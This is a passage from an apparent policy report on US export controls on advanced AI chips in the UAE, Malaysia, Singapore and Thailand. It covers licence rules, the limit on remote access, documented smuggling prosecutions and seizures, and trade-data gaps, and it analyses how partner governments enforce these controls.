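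- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its cloud business Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Other companies in the UAE still need a licence, although A&O Shearman reports that BIS will presume it should grant one. BIS also said it would look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

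The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. If G42 orders 1,000 chips and uses them in its own data centre, nobody needs a licence, but if it then passes 100 of them to an unlisted trading firm in Dubai, that transfer needs one. The condition does not cover intermediaries, so an unlisted trader may still handle a shipment on its way to a listed recipient. The Khan network did much of its work through such traders.

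Restrictions on particular uses and users also still apply after approval. These are in part 744 of the regulations, where BIS also placed its November limit on remote access. G42 can therefore receive chips without a licence, but it apparently still needs one to rent a large number of them to Chinese companies.

The rule imposes no new requirements on the UAE's government. BIS acted "in recognition of the UAE's commitment to implementing effective export controls", but it set no standard for those controls and did not specify what lapse would lose the country its new status. It could presumably still withdraw the status by amending the rule, which it had issued without public comment. BIS expected the change to save exporters about 50 licence applications and $950 in paperwork a year. Those applications had also let BIS review sales before the goods were shipped.

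G42 and Core42 face a firmer condition. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it. The rule does not define "U.S. company". A US headquarters would bring G42's parent company within reach of American courts, but its data centres and most of its staff could stay in Abu Dhabi.

The deadline keeps part of the reward revocable, as the theory of staged rewards recommends. G42 has almost nine months to import chips without a licence, and the rule doesn't limit how many. If BIS refused to renew the approval, G42 would lose access to the next generation of chips but keep those already delivered.

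### BIS's reasons and G42's record

Most of the reasons BIS gave for the July rule concern the UAE's value as a partner. It cited the country's help against Iran and its allies, its designation as a Major Defense Partner in 2024, its role in a recent American military operation, its importance as a trading hub, and its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States. On export controls, BIS called the UAE a "regional leader" and mentioned its own export control officer stationed there. It gave no figures for seizures, prosecutions or completed checks.

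In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting G42 because of its links with Chinese firms, including the telecoms and chip company Huawei. G42 denied any connection with the Chinese government or its military industry, and had already said it was phasing out Chinese hardware. Press reports have since described American intelligence from 2022 that G42 had passed technology with military uses to Huawei. The intelligence is not public, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the company's denial.

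The Federal Register notice does not mention Huawei. It says that BIS will judge new applicants partly by their "compliance capabilities and track record", but does not explain how G42 performed on either. Officials may have investigated the reports and found them wrong or out of date, or they may have believed them and decided that the relationship was worth the risk. If the reports are accurate, the transfers took place before G42 depended on American chips, when it had little to lose, so they would be weaker evidence of what it would do now.

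A comparison with Singapore also suggests that the quality of a country's controls did not decide its treatment. Singapore ranks well above both the UAE and Malaysia in the Peddling Peril Index, yet the UAE got a list of licence-free recipients in July, while Singapore and Malaysia got new licence requirements in November. The index doesn't measure controls on AI chips, and Singapore openly declines to enforce the American ones, which is a reasonable explanation for the difference. But a Malaysian official comparing the three countries could conclude that investment and military ties matter more than better customs work, and direct the ministry's effort accordingly.

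### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia's permit rule of 14 July 2025 imposes the strongest legal duty in these texts, because Malaysian officers can enforce it without American help. Anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, needs a permit under the Strategic Trade Act. An exporter that knows or suspects an unlisted item will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. The Act carries criminal penalties.

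The permit does not apply to imports, sales within Malaysia, or the rental of chips that stay in their racks. A trading company can therefore import a server and sell it to another local firm, and no one has to tell the ministry about either transaction until someone tries to export the server. If the last owner declares it as ordinary office equipment, port officers have no earlier record to check that description against.

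Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani admitted to parliament on 1 December 2026, more than 16 months after the permit rule began, that "we do not even know who is importing these chips" (The Straits Times, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). He had asked the United States for a list of the importers so that officials could register the equipment and watch for later shipments abroad.

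This request was sensible, and Washington loses little by granting it. American suppliers know whom they sold to, and BIS will learn more through the new licences and reports. But many sales to Malaysia before November 2026 needed no licence, so BIS may have to ask Nvidia and its distributors about the chips already there. A list would also settle the question of Malaysia's motive, because its government could not plead ignorance if it received names and quantities and still checked nobody.

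Since November, Malaysia has mostly passed American requirements on to companies. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government would notify 117 approved data centre projects once Washington officially told it what was required. By then, the American rule already applied to those projects' suppliers. The Straits Times reports that the government also pledged to tell operators not to host, lease space to or serve the firms that the United States had just blacklisted. This pledge goes beyond the permit rule because it covers services inside Malaysia, but telling operators what to do is weaker than passing a law with a penalty.

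### The trade agreement with the United States

Malaysia came closer to accepting a general duty in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which it signed with the United States on 26 October 2025. It agreed to align with American export controls and to keep its companies from undermining them. In return, the United States held its tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19 per cent and exempted some of them. No other text discussed here requires as much of a government, and Singapore has refused to make such a commitment.

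The signed agreement takes effect only after each side notifies the other that it has completed its own legal procedures. The two sides had not finished those procedures by February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the tariff did not authorise it. The ruling left Malaysia with much less to gain from completing the agreement. While the agreement is not in force, the clause does not bind Malaysia's customs service, but it is evidence of what Malaysia would promise in exchange for lower tariffs.

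The ministers' language in November 2026 fits this weaker status. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, promised that Malaysia would comply with whatever rules the relevant country set. Governments talk this way about foreign law, and the promise leaves open who in Malaysia would have to act.

### Licences for five countries

The November rule added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and elsewhere calls the risk "unacceptable". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. A neighbour that took over Malaysia's chip trade could therefore be added too, which makes it somewhat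 harder for smugglers to avoid the requirement by rerouting chips through another country.

BIS reviews applications for the five countries case by case. According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), BIS considers American security and foreign policy, how effective the destination's export controls are, and how well the destination's government coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A government's conduct can therefore help or harm every local company that wants chips. For example, Malaysia's data centres should find it easier to get licences if the country starts sharing customer records with BIS, but even those that follow the rules may wait longer for servers if customs misses a smuggled shipment.

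This could pressure host governments quite effectively, since data centre companies have money and political connections and would have a reason to lobby for stricter customs checks. But BIS has to distinguish negligent governments from unlucky ones, or the companies will learn that lobbying makes no difference. It would help if BIS told the host government which weakness had counted against an application.

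Recipients with an American headquarters or parent do not need the licence, provided that the seller files monthly reports listing the parties to each sale and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date. These reports contain much of the information Malaysia says it lacks, but sellers send them to BIS, not to Malaysia.

The exception lets much of the trade continue, because Western companies run many of Malaysia's biggest data centres. It also gives Microsoft or Google an advantage over a Malaysian competitor that has to wait for a licence. American officials can defend this by arguing that a company with an American parent is easier to punish. Malaysian operators may see it as a trade policy that favours American cloud companies, and their government will hear that complaint.

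Singapore responded by negotiating with the United States, and on 17 November the two governments agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for Singapore's continued access to American technology, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

### The limit on remote access

The November rule also restricts what data centres may do with chips after delivery. A supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The threshold applies to access by companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

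TPP measures a chip's maximum speed, adjusted for the size of the numbers it works with:

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions × bits per number

Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, can do about 989.5 trillion such steps a second with 8-bit numbers, which gives 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.9, so a data centre crosses the limit with its 758th H100, or about 95 servers of eight chips each. An analysis in the National Law Review (2026) puts the number for Nvidia's newer chips at 334 B200s or 223 B300s.

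This is a low limit for a data centre. An eight-chip H100 server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so 95 of them use about 1 megawatt before cooling. In May 2025 BIS had advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. If even a small part of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity powers AI chips rented to Chinese companies, many operators will need a licence.

Suppose that a Malaysian operator wants to buy more chips and one of its customers is a Singaporean company with a Chinese parent. The supplier has to go through several steps:

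1. It obtains the operator's customer checks, including what they found about direct and indirect ownership.
2. If the operator refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The supplier must then clear up the doubt or apply for a licence.
3. If Chinese companies will have access to more than 12 million TPP, the supplier needs a licence in any case.
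4. If it ships without one because access is below the limit, it must tell the operator that going above the limit later would require permission.

If the operator later crosses the limit, the operator or whoever else provides the access must apply, even if the original sale was lawful. The rule also covers a third-country customer that uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company.

Malaysia's government has no part in any of these steps. BIS gets the customer records by making them a condition of supply, so it doesn't need a Malaysian disclosure law. If Malaysia forbade operators to share the records, it would mainly hurt its own data centres, because suppliers would have to stop selling to them or ask for licences. However, the method depends on the diligence of suppliers, who want to make the sale. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg had a similar conflict of interest when their governments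 trusted them to describe their own exports.

### Ways around the limit

The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of centres linked so closely that they share work. A Chinese company could in principle rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. Each operator would provide about 11.1 million TPP, which is within the limit, but the company would have 7,000 chips in total. It couldn't easily train one large model across them, but it could run finished models or many smaller experiments. If BIS notices the pattern, it can close this gap by telling a particular supplier that it needs a licence.

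BIS also relies on its 2023 ban on exports "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. According to Holland & Knight, it reads those words to cover a data centre where one such company uses more than half of the computing power. The two tests catch different operators:

| Data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | New limit of 12 million TPP | Older ban, as BIS reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 (10 per cent) | Exceeded, at 15.8 million | Does not apply |
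| 600 H100s | 400 (67 per cent) | Not exceeded, at 6.3 million | Applies |
| 10,000 H100s | 700 (7 per cent) | Not exceeded, at 11.1 million | Does not apply |

Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social networks, are exempt. The exemption excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software. An outsider could not easily tell from a data centre's power use whether a Chinese internet company was ranking videos or training a chatbot on the same chips. BIS relies on the supplier to report on their use.

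The largest exception is for chips inside the United States. Because the rule covers exports, it does not restrict a Chinese company that rents chips from a data centre there, as the National Law Review points out. American authorities can supervise such a data centre more easily than one in Johor, so treating the two differently has some security basis. But a Malaysian operator that turns away a Chinese customer may lose that customer to an American competitor.

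### An awkward deadline

Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they must stop providing it or "face future export restrictions". The rule does not define "significant volume" here, but A&O Shearman think it is reasonable to read it as more than 12 million TPP.

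Applying could be risky for the operator. BIS maintains that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023 and advises anyone who broke the ban to report themselves. An operator whose main tenant has been Chinese since 2024 would give BIS evidence against itself by applying. If it says nothing, it may lose future chips. Some operators will presumably drop the customer quietly and hope nobody asks about the past. That would reduce remote access but leave BIS knowing little about how much there had been.

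BIS could avoid this by promising lenient treatment to operators that come forward by February. It could also use the licences to get information, since it will consider these applications case by case. Applications to ship most of the same chips to China face a presumption of refusal. The difference suggests that BIS is willing to let some Chinese customers stay if it can see who they are.

### Who owes what

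| Duty | Who owes it | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Bring security rules closer to American ones and prevent diversion (May 2025) | UAE government | None in the published summary |
| Become US companies by 6 April 2027 | G42 and Core42 | Approval expires unless BIS extends it |
| Get a permit to export American AI chips (July 2025) | Exporters in Malaysia | Criminal penalties under Malaysian law |
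| Align with American export controls (trade agreement) | Malaysian government, once the agreement is in force | Presumably the loss of its tariff terms |
| Get a licence to ship to the five countries | Suppliers and resellers | Penalties under American export law |
| Report monthly on sales to American-owned recipients there | Suppliers and resellers | The exception no longer applies |
| Pass on customer checks | Data centre operators | BIS presumes a forbidden use, so supply may stop |
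| Get a licence for remote access above the limit | Suppliers and operators | Penalties, or "future export restrictions" for existing providers |
| Not "tolerate evasion" (November 2026) | Any government | Several possible penalties, all at American discretion |

The duties on governments, unlike most of those on companies, come with no date, quantity or document that someone can check.

That is partly unavoidable, since BIS cannot order a foreign government to do anything, but it could still specify what it wants governments to do. In the November rule, BIS warns that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American control system, and that the people and firms involved could face Entity List designations or temporary export bans. It does not commit to using any of these measures. The rule's summary also gives no example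 of toleration, so a government cannot tell whether it would include failing to register importers, ignoring a tip from BIS, or merely having many Chinese tenants.

BIS did better in October 2022, when it set a 60-day deadline for checks and China soon let inspectors in. The United States might similarly demand that Malaysia register all importers of controlled chips by a certain date, in return for faster licences. It would have to supply the information Malaysia has asked for, and both sides could then see whether Malaysia had complied.

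BIS's 2007 threat to list "destinations of diversion concern" was about as vague as the present one. It probably sped up the UAE's export law, but not the regulations needed to apply it. A vague threat may be enough to get a government to take a visible step such as passing a law, but it is less useful for getting the tedious work of implementation done, because nobody has specified what that work is.

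### A licence requirement that BIS did not enforce

Partner governments also have to judge whether the United States will apply its own rules. In the July rule, BIS acknowledged that its regulations required a licence for the most advanced chips everywhere in the world, but said it was enforcing the requirement only for certain groups of countries and for companies with a parent in China or another embargoed country. It had announced this in May 2025, when it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. For about 18 months, a Malaysian company could therefore buy chips without the required licence, and BIS would not object.

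Remote access was even less clear. According to WilmerHale, BIS had advised that rentals fell outside its rules and had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress to control rentals. It then issued the November rule without that law.

The agency's commitment is also in some doubt. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is now the American government's official term for AI.) Agencies rarely stress that others wrote their regulations, and WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign of disagreement within the government. The rule is interim and open to comments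 until 19 January 2027, and companies may challenge BIS's authority in court.

Unclear and changing rules give a partner government a reason to wait. If Malaysia had closed data centres to Chinese tenants in 2024, it would have given up business that BIS's advice appeared to allow. If it does so now, a court ruling or another policy change could make the sacrifice pointless. This supports Chayes and Chayes's view that many failures to comply result from unclear rules.

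However, BIS never suspended the ban on shipping the most advanced chips without a licence to China or to Chinese-owned companies abroad. A government that ignored shipments of servers to China therefore cannot use the May 2025 announcement as an excuse. BIS's policy changes explain why a partner tolerated rentals and unlicensed local purchases, but not why it would tolerate false customs papers.

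### American sales to China

Partners can also complain that the United States itself sells advanced chips to China. Since January 2026 BIS has considered licences for some of these sales case by case, including sales of Nvidia's H200, which has more memory than the H100 but the same TPP of 15,832. A Chinese company might buy 1,000 H200s for a data centre in Shanghai with an American licence, while a Malaysian operator would need a licence to rent that company 1,000 of the same chips in Johor.

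The sales come with conditions, according to the Federal Register (2026). A maker's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

A state that licenses an activity can reasonably punish people who do it without a licence. The United States knows, at least on paper, who received licensed H200s and how many went to China, but it lacks this information for smuggled ones. Legal sales may also help enforcement by reducing demand for smuggled H200s, which would let customs officers concentrate on newer chips, for which BIS still refuses licences by default.

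But the H200 sales to China weaken the argument that partners should forgo profit for security. President Trump announced in December 2025 that the US government would take a 25 per cent share of the sales. A Malaysian minister can fairly ask why the money Malaysian data centres earn from Chinese customers is more dangerous than Washington's share. Mastanduno found that allies followed Cocom's rules best when the United States held its own exporters to the same standard, which it is hardly doing here.

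The enforcement condition from the theory section gives a rough idea of which complaint matters more. In that invented example, the state's own gain from stopping diversion was 1, enforcement cost it 6 in all, and with a 25 per cent chance of discovery the left side came to 8.5. If American sales to China convinced the state that this gain was zero, the left side would fall to 7.5 and the state would still enforce. If BIS's reversals instead lowered the expected chance of punishment from 50 to 30 per cent, the left side would fall to 1 + 0.25 × 0.3 × 60 = 5.5, and the state would stop enforcing.

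The result depends on the numbers, but it has a plausible explanation. Malaysia and Singapore never gained much directly from keeping chips out of China, so they had little to lose from the H200 sales. They cooperate largely to protect their access to American technology, so they need to know whether Washington will punish a lapse. The sales could still affect their cooperation if they take them as a sign that the United States is losing interest in the controls.

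The deadline of 17 February 2027 will give partners some evidence of whether BIS will enforce the November rule. If a large operator keeps serving Chinese companies without a licence and BIS cuts off its chip supply, other governments will have reason to take the rule seriously. Malaysia's ministry will have little reason to go through its list of tenants if BIS extends the deadline or overlooks the operator.

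## Court, customs and trade records on diverted chips

Until the February deadline passes, court cases and customs seizures are the best evidence of what governments do once someone suspects diversion. These records differ in how much they prove. A seizure establishes that officers found certain goods on a certain day. A charge is an accusation not yet tested in court, and BIS can put a company on the Entity List for posing a risk, without proving that it sent any chips to China. Most of the recent chip cases have not gone beyond accusation.

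### Singapore's fraud cases

Singapore does not enforce the American controls, but it prosecutes companies that lie to a supplier about who will use a server. Prosecutors there have relied on fraud and money laundering offences, so they need to show that somebody dishonestly made a false statement, but not that a server contained a controlled chip or ended up in China.

K. Shanmugam, then law and home affairs minister, said the investigation began with an anonymous tip that did not come from any government, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. On 26 February 2025, officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. Prosecutors soon charged three of them. The raids also followed press reports about Singaporean middlemen, so the police may have had more than one reason to act.

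Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, executives of the Aperia group falsely told the server makers Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers the group was buying. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports that another defendant, Li Ming, is similarly accused of telling Super Micro that a firm called Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out. In July 2026 prosecutors also charged four companies. Police barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million and seized S$1 million from bank accounts.

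On 13 November 2026, prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two companies in which he held senior posts, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. The largest number in the case is the 917 servers that police say the two companies acquired from Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy*. If Aperia obtained the servers by fraud, they are proceeds of crime, and the buyers allegedly had reasonable grounds to believe they were.

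Shi faces up to ten years in prison on each of 41 charges. For each charge, each company faces a fine of S$1 million or twice the value of the criminal benefit, whichever is higher. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* puts the value of the servers at over US$100 million, so fines based on the criminal benefit could be well above any profit on the resale. Fines that large would address the problem, raised in the theory section, that traders can treat local penalties as a business expense. But no court has yet imposed one, and all five people and six companies still have cases pending. Shi's case returns to court on 4 January 2027.

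The authorities do not claim that all 917 servers held Nvidia chips. If the total price was only slightly above US$100 million, the servers cost about $109,000 each on average. In another case, American prosecutors valued 27 controlled servers at $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each. Many of the 917 may therefore have contained older chips, fewer chips or none that the United States controls.

A conviction would also not establish where the servers ended up. They went from Singapore to Malaysia, and Shanmugam said in March 2025 that he didn't know whether they had gone any further. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," he said.

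### Megaspeed and the missing American records

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has reportedly imported more Nvidia hardware than any other firm in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg counted at least 136,000 processors, worth $4.6 billion, that the company imported between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors. The missing 50,000 or so could have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage, in transit or with a lawful buyer.

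Singapore began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025 over possible false declarations about servers sent on to Malaysia. It learned of US interest only when BIS came to inspect Megaspeed on 24 June. The home affairs ministry gives this account in The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. Police interviewed Huang, a former Megaspeed director, on the day of the inspection and impounded her passport. In February 2026 they concluded there was too little evidence that she had committed offences relating to the declarations. They warned her for playing down her role in the company, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

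Megaspeed says it has always prioritized compliance and has hired an American law firm to count its chips. Megaspeed has not disclosed what BIS examined in June 2025 or whether the inspectors found violations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. BIS moved to put Megaspeed on the Entity List 17 months after that inspection, along with two other companies in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand. The Straits Times reports that BIS cited a risk of diversion. Neither the Singaporean nor the Malaysian investigation has found that Megaspeed's hardware reached China.

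Singapore blames part of the delay on the United States. Its police wanted to compare Megaspeed's declarations with the records of Super Micro, an American company, but Super Micro gave them limited cooperation. The police raised this with American officials in July 2025 and have asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help several times since September 2025. The ministry says they have received "limited information or assistance".

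The complaint suits Singapore, which would rather not blame a slow investigation on its own lack of effort. But it gives dates and names the agencies, so American officials could easily have contradicted it, and they did not. The State Department had nothing to add, and the FBI did not reply to questions, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. The Justice Department pointed to its own case against three people tied to Super Micro. Prosecutors preparing that case may have had good reason to keep evidence from a foreign police force. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, allowed for this when she declined to speculate about the agencies' motives, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*.

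In the theory of indirect control, Singapore is the agent and the United States is the principal. Singapore lacked information that US agencies and companies held. If the United States withholds sales records, it cannot infer much from Singapore's failure to bring charges.

Singapore's government knows much more about chips that stay in the country. Prime Minister Wong says it knows "exactly how they are deployed" in local data centres, The Straits Times reports. But these are only a small share of the chips sold through Singapore.

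### Servers at Kuala Lumpur airport

Malaysian customs officers have stopped servers before they left the country. On 5 June 2026, they found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in a warehouse in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The papers described the servers as "computer components". Customs valued them at RM52.9 million, about US$13 million, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. On 15 October, officers found another 30 servers in the zone, worth RM49.5 million and labelled "electronic components".

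Both shipments had arrived from abroad and were bound for another Asian country. According to CNA's *Malaysian customs foil US$13 million AI chip smuggling bid*, officials would not name that country or say where the June servers had come from. Customs has not confirmed that the destination was China, though that is the obvious guess.

AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs attributes at least five cases to one syndicate and values them at more than RM100 million in total. The two known seizures alone total RM102.4 million, so the other three were very small unless the official total is a large understatement. NDTV's *Malaysia Seizes AI Chips Worth $12 Million At Airport* dates all five to 2026, after Malaysia's permit rule.

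Officers questioned the Malaysian companies that had handled the two shipments, but no arrests had been reported by 28 October, according to AviationPros' *Malaysian Airport Customs Seize $12.1 Million in Suspected Smuggled AI Chips*. The case resembles the UAE after 2007, where officials stopped particular cargoes more readily than they punished the traders behind them. The comparison may be unfair, since the Malaysian investigation was less than two weeks old at that date.

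### The disputed gap in Malaysian law

At the end of November 2026, Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said it had traced a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre to a customer in Malaysia. It matched the serial numbers to a sample unit it had delivered in late 2025. Gigabyte says that it had the necessary export permits, that the sale terms barred resale to restricted destinations, and that it has asked the customer to explain. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* adds that financing documents link the rack to a site associated with the former Megaspeed director, though this does not establish who moved the rack.

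This is unusually good evidence of diversion because the manufacturer's records identify the same equipment at the start and end of its route. However, it covers only 72 chips, and how they got from the Malaysian buyer to Shanghai is still unknown.

The Rakyat Post also writes that the Malaysian government admits it has no specific law against physically re-exporting chips. That seems to conflict with the July 2025 permit rule, which applies to exports and transit. Gigabyte delivered the rack after the rule took effect, so anyone who later sent it abroad should have needed a permit.

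The June airport case suggests a possible gap in enforcement. *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (Malay Mail, 2026) reports that customs is investigating the case under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act and suspects transactions involving "unlisted items and restricted activities". Officials also cited the duty to give 30 days' notice of suspected misuse. Prosecutors have much less to prove if shipping the chips without a permit is an offence in itself. If they have to rely on the notice duty, they must prove what the exporter knew or should have suspected, and a freight company could answer that it believed the label on the box.

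According to news reports based on the customs briefings, the re-export required a permit, which supports the stricter reading. A prosecution would settle the question. False labels should help the government under either reading, because an honest exporter would have no obvious reason to call an AI server an electronic component.

### What Malaysia has said about Speedmatrix

Malaysia's trade ministry changed its position on Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, within three days. On 10 November 2026 the minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the company was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". On 13 November his ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported the chips and, if so, whether that was legal. It added that its visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant were routine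 monitoring and had not cleared the company, according to The Straits Times. Prime Minister Anwar said the same day that he had seen no indication of chips leaving Malaysia.

These statements are consistent if the ministry had made only routine visits by 10 November and began asking about exports afterwards. In that case, it started the enquiry only in response to public attention, since reports about Megaspeed's possible role in diversion had been circulating since October 2025. Anwar said that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request, although Shanmugam had said in March 2025 that Singapore was asking Malaysian law enforcement for information. Shanmugam was speaking about the servers in the fraud case, and a request between police forces may not count as a formal request between governments.

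Malaysia had notice of the general problem by March 2025, when its previous trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that the United States wanted it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips and that he had formed a task force with the digital minister, according to Fortune (2025). More than 20 months later, his successor admitted that the government still didn't know who was importing the chips. Nvidia has some of the missing information because it requires its cloud partners to report on their customers. It also requires them to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services.

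The suspicion has already disrupted financing for planned Malaysian data centres. Banking executives told The Straits Times that about half of the deals had stalled, and one said that no lender would finance a company once the United States opened a probe into it. An operator can therefore lose financing long before any court rules on its case, and this may happen to honest operators too.

### Orders in the names of Thai companies

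The best-documented Thai case involves two orders that were never completed. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, who said he represented a company in Thailand, ordered 750 servers from a Californian supplier for about $170 million, including 600 with chips that needed a licence for export to China. English certified that the equipment was not for China and had paid over $20 million by January 2024. During a compliance review, the chip manufacturer could not verify a legitimate end user in Thailand, and the order fell through. An order for 500 servers through a second Thai company failed in the same year.

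American prosecutors have charged a man named English and two other men with conspiracy, according to Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* (2026). A private check stopped the deal before anything was shipped. The seller lost a large sale as a result, so suppliers do not always ignore warning signs when money is at stake.

A larger allegation followed in May 2026, when American authorities publicly accused a Bangkok firm with links to Thailand's national AI programme of helping to divert billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers to Chinese companies, including Alibaba, according to Fulcrum. This firm may be the unnamed Southeast Asian company in the American case against people tied to Super Micro. If so, adding the two allegations together would count the same servers twice.

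### The American indictments

In March 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and two others. Prosecutors allege that they routed about $2.5 billion of servers to China through a front company in Southeast Asia. Super Micro faces no charges.

The front company allegedly bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, but prosecutors explicitly place only $510 million worth in China, from April and May 2025. They also say that the company could not have stored or used so many servers and that most went to China through brokers. That is a reasonable inference about where the rest went, but it is weaker evidence than a delivery record.

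This case also involves the alleged dummy servers, which carried copied labels to satisfy inspectors. The method was already public. Allen's 2025 *Written Testimony* to a House committee cited a December 2024 report by the news site The Information, which found that smugglers who were warned of an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines.

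In October 2026 prosecutors charged Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer in California, accusing him of using false paperwork to send over $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. He faces up to 50 years in prison on three counts, according to CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers*. One shipment, the 27 servers used above as a price guide, allegedly went through Kuala Lumpur to a buyer in China.

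Malaysia did not stop those servers, but this was not a lapse by its customs service, because the country did not yet require a permit for American AI chips in 2023 and 2024. The October 2026 seizure is a fairer test of Malaysian enforcement because officers had a rule to apply by then.

### Who noticed first

| Case | First known source of suspicion | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Aperia and its buyers | Anonymous tip to the Singaporean authorities | Charges against five people and six companies |
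| Megaspeed | Singapore police and BIS, separately | Investigations open; Entity List since November 2026 |
| 102 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport | Malaysian customs inspections | No reported arrests by late October 2026 |
| Rack in Shanghai | Not public; Gigabyte traced its route | Gigabyte seeking an explanation from the buyer |
| Orders for Thai companies | Compliance review before the sale | US charges against three people |
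| Super Micro | Probably BIS, which held up shipments to the front company | US charges against three people |
| Earthmade | Not public; American investigators brought the case | US charges against the owner |

Singapore and Malaysia each found something without waiting for Washington. Singapore opened its investigation of Megaspeed before it knew of the American one, which is evidence that it doesn't act only under direct pressure. But it was acting to protect its reputation, and its February 2025 raids came while American officials were asking how the Chinese company DeepSeek had obtained its chips.

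The largest completed schemes on the list, by alleged value, led to charges in the United States. Access to sellers' records could explain this, even if Asian officials were just as willing to investigate. An investigator with those records can reconstruct two years of orders, while a customs officer finds one shipment at a time. American investigators can compel American companies to hand over their records, which Singapore's police could not do with Super Micro.

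### What trade statistics add

Investigators can sometimes spot unusual trade in public statistics without waiting for a tip. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Malaysia's data centres were growing fast and buyers wanted to stock up before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect, so the jump does not by itself suggest smuggling, but a customs service can use it to decide where to look.

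A comparison of Chinese and Malaysian records is more suggestive. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Here the goods are missing from the exporter's records, whereas in the trade with Russia's neighbours they were missing from the importers'. A chip smuggler has to deceive Malaysian customs but has less reason to deceive Chinese officials, because China does not forbid the sale of these chips.

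Freight and insurance could explain a small difference but not one of $3.2 billion. Lawful transit might explain more of it, because goods that only pass through a free trade zone may not enter Malaysia's export figures, although China could still record them as coming from Malaysia. The category also includes ordinary servers. If the whole gap were controlled servers at the Earthmade price of $281,000 each, it would amount to about 11,000 servers, or around 90,000 chips at eight per server.

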